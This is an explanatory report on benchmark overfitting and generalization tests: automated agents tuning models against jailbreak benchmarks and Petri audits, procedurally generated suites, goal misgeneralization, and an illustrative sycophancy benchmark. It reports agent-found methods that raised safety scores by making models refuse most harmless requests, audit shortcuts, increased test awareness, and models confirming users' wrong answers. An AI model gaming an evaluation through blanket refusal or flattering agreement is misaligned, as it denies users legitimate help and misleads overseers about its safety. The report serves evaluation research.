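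A later, larger version of the experiment covered jailbreaks. Three teams, with eight agents per team, worked on different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. The table shows how much of the gap the median agent's best method closed on the benchmark that agent worked on.

| Team's only benchmark | Gap closed on it |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

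Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not been tuned for. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, and for every team one score rose and the other two fell. In the main run, by contrast, the agents worked on HarmBench and two sets of JailbreakBench attacks, and their top method also improved the model on StrongREJECT.

A model can also raise its jailbreak score by refusing everything, so a separate check rejected methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted methods closed 28.6%. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The least helpful model complied with 6% of harmless requests, and the minimum for passing was 58%.

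These results support tuning on several benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible. The results don't show how many are enough. They also don't show whether the number of benchmarks matters more than their variety, because the experiment changed both together. The jailbreak experiment compared only three winners, each on three unfamiliar tests.

An earlier experiment with agents of the same kind also found uneven transfer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents were asked to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. On a single dataset of preferences between chat replies, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in a week. The agents' best method also worked on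 mathematics and programming data. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were poorer there. When the team tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than human judgement, determine whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimization pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice. The single-benchmark experiments suggest that something similar can happen with an automatic score. The agents found real improvements on the benchmark they were given, but the failures were in areas it did not test. No independent team appears to have published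 a replication of the study or a direct reply.

### When the audit becomes the target

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues had agents tune directly for Petri scores. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score, where lower is safer, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Petri was no longer a final test, since the agents had seen its scores throughout.

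The researchers had anticipated several ways to get a good audit score without becoming safer, so they rejected models that produced gibberish, showed more awareness of being tested, became significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours, or refused harmless requests more often than before. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 on a measure similar to the percentage of the gap closed, while the best accepted one reached 21.6. The rejected model looked safer on nine of the ten behaviours but refused too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run and 84 of the 90 in the other. The researchers caught this shortcut because they had anticipated it, and they would have mistaken an unanticipated one for progress.

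Chen and colleagues used the same approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit the agents were optimising against, and Chen and colleagues report no separate test of that model.

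## Procedurally generated test suites

A procedural generator is a program that produces any number of tests from a few instructions. It is a cheaper source of fresh tests than Petri's model-written scenarios. An organiser can use it to replace every test item before each scoring, which removes most sample overfitting. Whether the new items also expose shift overfitting depends on what the program can vary.

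### How a generator works

A generator needs a set of parameters, a rule for sampling their values, a way of turning the values into a task, and an automatic score. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, has a template for each problem, and Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) print one of them in *LPDS*. It works as follows:

1. Parameters: The template has slots for a cook's name, a food, the number of pieces the cook peels per minute (4 to 15), the number that fit in one batch (20 to 50, in steps of 5), the minutes needed to sauté a batch (5 to 20) and the total number of pieces (60 to 200, in steps of 10).
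2. Sampling rule: The program draws a value for each slot. It keeps only combinations in which the peeling rate and the batch size both divide the total exactly.
3. Rendered task: The program puts the values into fixed wording. For example, Claire can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 shrimps in 10 minutes, and the question is how long she needs for 90.
4. Score: A formula gives the answer, here 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The program compares it with the last number in the model's response.

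The sampling rule affects the test more than the list of ranges suggests. The ranges allow 20,160 combinations, but only 2,096 satisfy both conditions. If the program draws values uniformly and discards the invalid combinations, 32% of the problems will total 120 or 180, and none will total 110, 130, 170 or 190. With different names and foods, this one template yields many thousands of problems, and the same formula solves all of them.

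### Game levels in Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 video games that includes CoinRun. For each level, the generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. Each game's built-in reward is the score. More than 99% of the levels are thought to be solvable, though the generator doesn't guarantee it.

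In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

In a second experiment, agents played the training levels in a fixed order and had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels. Shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

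The recommended Procgen test uses 500 training levels, or 200 in the easier version of each game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses this test, training agents on the first 200 levels and testing them on an unlimited set of levels starting at level 200. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) reports a significant improvement on unseen Procgen levels, so earlier agents had left room for improvement.

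Procgen measures how well an agent handles new samples from a known distribution. The levels differ in appearance and layout, but the rules of movement and the rewards stay the same. In ordinary CoinRun, an agent that has only learned to move right can do well on any number of unseen levels. Langosco and colleagues had to change the generator to expose that proxy.

### Templated problems in GSM-Symbolic

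Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created *GSM-Symbolic* by turning 100 problems from GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic, into templates. They sampled 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. They checked that each template reproduced the original answer when given the original numbers, read ten samples per template, and reviewed every question that fewer than two models had solved.

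GSM-Symbolic also introduces a variant called GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

The table shows accuracy for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
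|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that language models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

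The statistical evidence for the first drop is weaker than it looks because Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when comparing it with the 50 new scores, although it comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

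Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, and found a significant change in accuracy for only 8 models. They also found that the generated problems contain larger numbers than the originals. Once they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8 models.

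The larger numbers seem to be a side effect of the sampling rule. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to stay close to the original ranges, but many combinations failed the conditions, so they widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid problems. A generator can therefore make a test harder even when its designers meant to change only surface details.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the test versions are sampled at random or chosen for difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues searched the templates for versions that would be hard for each model. They changed one slot at a time and kept the versions on which the model's internal activity differed most from its activity when it answered correctly. Compared with the original problems, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell by 9.7% on random versions and by 17.6% on those found by the search. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 2.2% and 9.0%. Random sampling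 estimates how often a model fails. The search helps find failures, but it produces a different test for each model, so its results are less suitable for ranking models.

### Current models on generated tests

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports new tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant statement to add to each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. The drop in accuracy on these questions almost exactly matched the one reported in 2024.

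However, many of the statements were not clearly irrelevant. For example, one problem gave the weight of some bags and added that the same bags held 8 kg last season. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 statements as irrelevant. On the questions containing those 117 statements, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

With only 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points. GPT-5.5 may also have called some statements ambiguous because it misread them the same way the tested models did. Still, the result is strong evidence against a general inability to ignore irrelevant information, and the report concludes that these models handle elementary arithmetic robustly.

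*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 42 types of change to 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Of the changes, 22 are made before the robot starts, such as repositioning the camera, and 20 are made while it is working, such as moving an object. The 17 control systems tested succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of ordinary trials, but in only 33.9% to 71.2% of trials with changes made beforehand and 35.3% to 81.8% of trials with changes made during the task. In earlier trials on the underlying tasks, some systems carried out the usual grasping movement even after the experimenters had removed the object.

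### Levels that separate the goal from the proxy

To test for goal misgeneralization, a generator must produce levels where the goal and the proxy require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines such levels precisely and studies how many an agent needs in training.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

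Under these definitions, ordinary training can miss the problem. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α ≤ ε, it may settle on this policy. In deployment, the loss can be greater than βC. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy would lose at most 0.001 in training but could lose more than 0.5 in deployment.

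The proposed remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. For policy π on level θ,

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst possible selection of levels. An agent that ignores the true goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so a procedure that selects high-regret levels will show it many of them, even if nobody has identified the proxy. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels from the generator.

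The experiments compared three training methods. Domain randomization draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to stored levels. The experimenters varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels in three mazes.

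| Maze | True goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was the best combination. It was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

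Computing exact regret required a program that could solve every maze, and such a program would rarely exist for a realistic task. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as an estimate of the best possible return. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where distinguishing levels had few chests and agents seldom achieved a high return by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than domain randomization.

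All of these methods depend on a generator that can produce distinguishing levels. Prioritized replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Training also needs a correct reward on those levels. The proof, too, covers only levels that the generator can produce.

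This requirement is weaker than having to know the proxy, because a designer might let the cheese move for variety without thinking about corners. But if an organiser publishes a generator that separates the goal from the proxy, the benchmark's shift is public, and developers can train their agents on it.

### New values and new kinds of shift

A generator can test an agent on parameter values that were missing from training. If the agent trained with weights of 1 and 3 kg, a test at 2 kg requires interpolation and a test at 5 kg requires extrapolation. In both cases, the designer already knew that weight might vary. If the generator has no parameter for the object's colour, testing more weights will never reveal that the agent has learned to follow colour.

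In *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*, Zhou (2026) trained world models, which learn to predict how their environment will respond so that a planner can choose actions. The training used probes, which are controlled changes to a simulator, and the tests used new parameter values or combinations from the same family of probes. Zhou does not "claim generalization to genuinely new probe operators".

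The test was still useful because it revealed a much larger gap between methods than a test under familiar conditions would have. Zhou's method beat a close rival, which had the same information in training, by 8.9 points under familiar conditions and by 26.1 points under the shift.

We can learn very little from new test items if they involve no distribution shift. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a language model on the training questions of a mathematics benchmark and another on the test questions. The first scored 74.04% on the test and the second 74.00%, compared with 68.80% before training. Training on the test questions gave no advantage, so a good score on unseen questions from that benchmark is weak evidence of broader ability.

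Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) make it easier to change the dimension of variation in *ControlledShifts*, a benchmark for systems that predict the movements of road users. They start with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and divide them using two functions. A characterization function describes each scene, for instance with a number. A splitting function uses these descriptions to choose which scenes to hold out for the test. Designers can replace either function without changing the other.

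Two of the three published benchmarks score each scene and hold out the 15% with the highest scores. One bases the score on the number of road users that have no influence on the car, and the other on how relevant the scene is to safety. The third groups scenes with similar road layouts and holds out the most distinctive groups.

In the first of these benchmarks, the experimenters also removed the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, which should ideally not change the predictions. A system called Wayformer had 21% more error in predicting final positions, compared with 1% more when the experimenters divided the scenes at random. A simple baseline that received no information about the road or other road users also got worse, by 12%, so part of Wayformer's decline probably comes from the test scenes being harder to predict.

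With this design, an organiser can retire a dimension that developers have learned to handle and introduce another without collecting new data. Someone still has to think of the new dimension, and the recordings must contain enough scenes that vary along it.

Model-written tests don't need a fixed list of parameters. A model such as Petri's auditor can invent situations that the benchmark's designers had not considered, but the range of tests depends on the model and its instructions. If the model keeps reusing a few ideas, a thousand scenarios may contain only a handful of different shifts. Quality also varies. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid ambiguity and given three examples to follow, but the two models that audited its statements rejected most of them. The auditors also disagreed with each other, accepting 12% and 36%. An organiser who uses model-written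 tests needs a way to check that each test is valid and to count the kinds of shift in the set.

### How many shifts are needed

If a benchmark is meant to estimate how a method will do under a new shift, each shift counts as one observation. Suppose that the organiser draws k shifts independently from a defined family and records a success rate between 0 and 1 for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average differs from the family's true average by ε or more is at most

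2 · exp(−2kε²)

Setting this to 5% gives

k = ln(40) / (2ε²)

The organiser needs 185 shifts (3.689/0.02 ≈ 184.4, rounded up) to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence, and 47 to get within 0.2. These figures hold for any distribution of success rates. A normal approximation would lower them to 97 and 25 even in the worst case, but it is less reliable with few shifts.

Testing more items under the same shift doesn't replace testing more shifts. With m items per shift, the variance of the measured average is

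τ²/k + σ²/(km)

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between shifts and σ² is the average variance between items within a shift. Increasing m reduces only the second term.

Suppose a method succeeds 90% of the time on half the shifts in a family and 10% of the time on the other half, so its true average is 50%. The table shows what three different tests would probably find.

| Test | Total items | Likely result |
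|---|---|---|
| 1 shift, 10,000 items | 10,000 | About 90% or about 10% |
| 185 shifts, 1 item each | 185 | 43% to 57% |
| 185 shifts, 50 items each | 9,250 | 44% to 56% |

The first test measures performance under its one shift very precisely, but its result is always about 40 points away from the average. The second test comes much closer with less than a fiftieth as many items, and adding 49 more items per shift improves its estimate only slightly. This affects how much work a suite takes to build, because a new item from an existing generator takes almost none, while a new kind of shift usually has to be designed.

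Related shifts provide less information than independent ones because a method that passes one is likely to pass the others. Moving a coin to the left and moving it upwards, for instance, both test whether an agent has learned a fixed position. If shifts come in groups of g, and the results of two shifts in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then k shifts are worth roughly

k / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

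independent ones. With 200 shifts in 20 groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 36, fewer than the 47 needed for an error of 0.2. If shifts within a group always gave the same result, the 200 would be worth only 20.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* contains 1,648 altered tasks, 335 of them for evaluation, but only 42 types of change. If those types were independent random draws from a wider family, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of 21 points for the average over that family. Treating the 335 evaluation tasks as independent would give a margin of 7 points, which is far too small for predicting performance under a new type of change.

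Even 42 may be too high, since several types are the same change made either before or during the task. But shifts with similar descriptions can produce different results. A system called LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of trials when the camera changed before the task and in 60.8% when it changed during the task. Organisers should therefore estimate the correlation between shifts from the results of many methods, not only from how similar the shifts look.

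A good average can also hide rare failures. If a method fails completely on 5% of the shifts in a family, a random sample must contain 59 shifts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that causes failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the method fails on 1% of shifts, the sample must contain 299.

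## Building a benchmark from these parts

Official guidance deals more with using benchmarks than with building them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the US standards agency's January 2026 draft guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes building evaluations from its best-practice document. The design below therefore draws mainly on research practice. Nobody has built this benchmark, and all its scores are invented for illustration.

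### The assistant and its training

The benchmark tests whether a language-model assistant has learned to give correct answers or only answers its users approve of. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) created a suitable training condition by fine-tuning a small model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer. The example replies praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the problem. Agreeing with the user was therefore always correct in training, and the trained model also learned to confirm wrong answers.

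The illustrative benchmark extends this arrangement to several school subjects. Its organiser fixes the training conversations and forbids teams to add any with mistaken users, because that would be like scattering the coins in CoinRun's training levels. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) restricts added training data for a similar reason and lets a method see only one test example at a time.

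Each test question comes in three versions, as in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), with the user proposing no answer, a correct answer or a wrong one. The main score is how often the assistant still gives the correct answer when the user proposes a wrong one. The version with a correct proposal matches the training data and serves as the in-domain check. The organiser runs all three versions on the same trained model.

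This score needs questions with checkable answers, so the benchmark covers only factual sycophancy, where a model accepts a false claim. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates this from opinion sycophancy, where a model gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's view. An organiser who wanted to include judgements could score them for consistency. One test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents a personal conflict from both sides and counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both.

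The table lists the parts of the design.

| Part | Contents | Overfitting it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Public shifts | 12 shifts with a published generator; fresh questions for the final scores | Sample overfitting |
| Validation shifts | 8 shifts with an undisclosed construction; 10 yes-or-no answers per team | Sample overfitting to the validation questions, and some shift overfitting to the public shifts |
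| Sealed shifts | 24 shifts that differ in kind; one scoring per team | Shift overfitting |
| Exploit baselines | Programs that use only knowledge of the public shifts | Shift overfitting, by showing how much it can add to a score |
| In-domain check | Conversations like those in training, on the same trained model | Shift overfitting that damages ordinary performance |
| Declaration | What the team knew and tried | Both, through disclosure |
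| Selection rule | How the team picks its final version | Both |
| Retirement rule | A date or trigger for each shift | Both, as they build up over time |

### Public, validation and sealed shifts

In the public shifts, users propose wrong answers or object to correct ones. The generator varies the subject, the wording and the number of objections. Wording matters even when the kind of pressure stays the same. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier work in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user's view was presented as a question instead of an assertion.

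The validation group gives teams limited warning when a method works only on the public shifts. A team may ask ten times whether a new version beats its best so far by at least 2 points, averaged over all eight validation shifts. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2,047 different versions, counting the final entry. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,300 questions keep all their measured scores within 3 points of their true values with 95% confidence, so 800 generated questions per shift are enough. This guarantee covers only fresh questions under those eight shifts, and only if teams don't share the yes-or-no answers they receive. Because those answers reveal something about the shifts, the organiser never moves a validation shift into the sealed group.

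A sealed shift should be a new type of sycophancy, not a reworded public shift. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports separate results for a new type of sycophancy, a new dataset and a reworded objection, and only the first corresponds to a sealed shift here. For example, the user might ask for a proof of a false theorem, or describe a picture incorrectly. Approval might also come from someone else, such as a manager who will read the reply and is known to favour one answer. These examples are now public, so a real organiser would need to commit to others in advance and have an independent custodian keep them secret.

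Even then, developers will know that the benchmark concerns sycophancy, so it tests only unfamiliar forms of a known failure.

### Baselines that exploit the public shifts

The organiser writes two programs that rely only on the fact that users in the public shifts are wrong. One, the contradictor, always rejects the user's proposal. It can do well on the public shifts, but it fails the in-domain check because it also rejects correct proposals.

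The filter deletes every sentence in which the user proposes an answer and repeats its previous reply when the user objects. It passes the in-domain check, although the underlying model defers to users as much as before. That deference shows up only under a shift in which approval takes another form.

Benchmarks should require such baselines. Inverted guessing on VQA-CP beat the published methods on some question types, and crude strategies can succeed on other benchmarks too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A method can be useful without beating the filter on the public shifts, but if it beats ordinary training only on those shifts, it has achieved nothing that the filter could not.

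### Choosing sealed shifts when generalization is hard to predict

A change of subject alone may not expose a proxy. Clymer and colleagues trained a language model to judge answers to Python programming questions, and it was then 84% accurate at judging answers about US history. But their models often failed on specially designed questions, such as ones that offered $100 for a wrong answer. An organiser must therefore choose a sealed shift that separates the goal from the proxy, however far the shift is from the training data.

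Predicting the effects of training is difficult even for a strong AI system. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, October 2026) reports how raising one trait in a language model changes others. It covers three models and 24 traits, including sycophancy, cooperation and power-seeking. In the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 example replies that showed one trait, then measured the other traits. The table shows how well different sources predicted these side effects.

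| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The same model's average side effects when trained for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Forecasts by the fine-tuned models themselves | 0.24 |

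The best predictor required running the experiment on other models, so it is closer to a pilot study than to a forecast. Even a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half the variation in ranks. Much of what could be predicted had little to do with the trait in question, since predicting from a model's average side effects alone gave a correlation of 0.58. Some results were also surprising; for example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

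Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the example replies never showed one trait in isolation. The study also measured changes in other traits, whereas the illustrative benchmark measures one trait in unfamiliar situations. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose sealed shifts by asking an expert or a model which ones will be revealing.

The organiser can instead write about 60 candidates, covering many ways of expressing approval, and test them on two models that no team will use. Because side effects differed between training methods, the pilot should include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also needs a control model fine-tuned on neutral conversations, since Hunter and colleagues found that even training aimed at no trait in particular shifted behaviour. The organiser then draws 24 shifts at random from the candidates that pass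 two checks:

- Ordinary training scores between 20% and 80%, which leaves room for improvement and decline.
- The filter beats ordinary training by no more than 5 points, which is a practical test of whether the shift differs in kind from the public ones.

The second check guarantees that the filter will do badly on the sealed shifts and also disadvantages methods that resemble the filter. As with ImageNet-C̄, the results may exaggerate how much such methods would lose under a typical new shift.

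### What teams declare and fix in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to a plan before collecting the results. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose two registrations, one before training and one before testing. They tried this with machine-learning researchers, several of whom might have overestimated their models' performance without the protocol.

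In the illustrative benchmark, a team first declares its method and everything it knows about the shifts. Just before the sealed scoring, it declares its final settings and how many versions it tried. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) recommends this kind of disclosure because trying another version is so easy. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 defensible ways. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

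A team that uses inoculation prompting, the method Wichers and colleagues proposed, should declare that it named the proxy and how many wordings it tried. The method adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, so that the model is less likely to show that behaviour when nobody asks for it. For the divisor problems, the added instruction stated that the user was correct. Most such instructions reduced sycophancy, including on other tasks. But the developer has to know the proxy, because instructions that named the wrong one worked much worse in a separate experiment with restaurant reviews. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" also made the method much less effective.

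Every team follows the same selection rule. A team may try 20 settings, all with the same number of training steps. It discards any that lower accuracy on the in-domain check by more than 2 points, ranks the rest by public score and submits up to ten of them to validation in that order. The last version to receive a "yes" is the final entry. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) similarly reserves one environment for choosing models and tests them on another.

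### The difference in gains

A simple measure of shift overfitting compares a method's gain over ordinary training on the two groups of shifts:

D = (M_public − B_public) − (M_sealed − B_sealed)

M is the method's average score and B is the score of ordinary training. *GIM* (2026) similarly compares scores on 615 public and 205 private problems to detect leaked questions. Because those two groups are balanced, a gap between their scores would indicate sample overfitting. In the illustrative benchmark, the public scores come from fresh questions, so D mainly reflects shift overfitting.

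Suppose three teams enter. Method A penalizes the model for relying on text that follows phrases like "I think the answer is". Method B trains several models that fit the training data in different ways and combines them. Method C makes a small change to the training procedure. The table gives scores in percent and gains in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Entry | Public score | Sealed score | Public gain | Sealed gain | D |
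|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 42 | – | – | – |
| Filter | 92 | 44 | 52 ± 8 | 2 ± 7 | 50 ± 10 |
| Method A | 85 | 50 | 45 ± 8 | 8 ± 7 | 37 ± 10 |
| Method B | 68 | 66 | 28 ± 8 | 24 ± 7 | 4 ± 10 |
| Method C | 46 | 47 | 6 ± 8 | 5 ± 7 | 1 ± 10 |

Method A leads by a wide margin on the public shifts, but most of its gain disappears on the sealed ones. The remaining 8 points probably reflect a small general improvement. Method B keeps most of its gain, although the interval for D includes losses of up to 14 points, half of the public gain. Method C has the smallest D only because it changes little. The organiser should therefore rank methods by their sealed gain and use D to judge how far to trust their public scores.

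The intervals assume that gains vary between shifts with a standard deviation of 12 points in the public group and 16 in the sealed group. The standard error of D is then

√(12²/12 + 16²/24) ≈ 4.8 points

which gives a margin of about 10. With only 6 sealed shifts, the margin would be about 17. Twenty-four is also well below the 47 independent shifts needed for an error of 0.2 without assumptions about the distribution, so these intervals rely on the gains being roughly normal. Related shifts would make them wider.

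Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, because an unusually good run may score well on every shift. The organiser should train each method several times and analyse questions, shifts and runs together. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which handle data with several sources of variation, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

### How difficulty and ceilings distort the measure

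D can be large even when there is no shift overfitting, if the sealed questions are harder. Suppose the assistant can answer 95% of the public questions and 60% of the sealed ones when nobody proposes an answer. After ordinary training it gives in to the user 60% of the time, and a new method halves this to 30% in both groups. Accuracy rises from 38% to 66.5% on the public shifts, a gain of 28.5 points, and from 24% to 42% on the sealed shifts, a gain of 18. D, the difference between these gains, is 10.5 points, although the method works equally well in both groups.

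Clymer and colleagues correct for this by dividing a method's gain by the accuracy the model can attain on the task. In the example, both gains become 0.30 and D becomes zero. They estimate attainable accuracy by training on data from the test task. This estimate can be misleading if the model learns a new skill or picks up a cue from that data. The organiser can avoid the problem by counting only questions that every entry answers correctly when the user proposes no answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses 1,000 questions chosen in a similar way.

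Ceilings can distort D in either direction. If ordinary training already scores 90% on the sealed shifts and 40% on the public ones, a perfect method gains 10 points on the sealed shifts and 60 on the public ones. D is then 50, the same as for the filter. If ordinary training instead scores 90% on the public shifts and 40% on the sealed ones, a narrow method that reaches 100% and 48% has a D of only 2 points, because it could gain at most 10 points on the public shifts.

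The pilot's limits of 20% and 80% remove the worst cases, and the organiser should apply them to the public shifts as well. Vaccaro recommends setting such rules in advance, for instance switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Hunter and colleagues instead measured changes on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, an improvement from 40% to 75% equals one from 90% to 97.6%. But no scale can recover differences between methods that all score 100%.

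### When to retire each shift

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, recommend planning a benchmark's retirement when creating it. Their grounds for retirement include scores near the maximum, leaked questions, wrong labels and assumptions that no longer hold. A public shift meets the last of these once developers have prepared for it. In the illustrative benchmark, each group has its own rule:

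- Sealed shifts retire when the organiser publishes the results. They then join the public group.
- Validation shifts retire after 12 months, or earlier if a team's declaration shows that it has worked out how they differ from training.
- Public shifts retire after three years, or once ordinary training scores above 80%. Teams may still practise on them.

Repairs to the benchmark get a new version number. San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish these partial changes from full retirement, so that a few wrong labels don't invalidate a whole benchmark.

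The score that triggers a benchmark's retirement should depend on the highest score attainable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a programming benchmark it had released 18 months earlier. The best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without prior knowledge of the tasks might not get far above 84%. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce solutions or exact details of some tasks from memory.

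### Costs

Retiring the sealed shifts after every round makes results harder to compare over time. A rise from 66% this year to 70% next year may reflect easier shifts. The organiser therefore has to keep old entries working and rerun some of them on each new set. Companies may also resist retiring the shifts. San Joaquin and colleagues note that AI developers have little incentive to abandon benchmarks on which their models look good.

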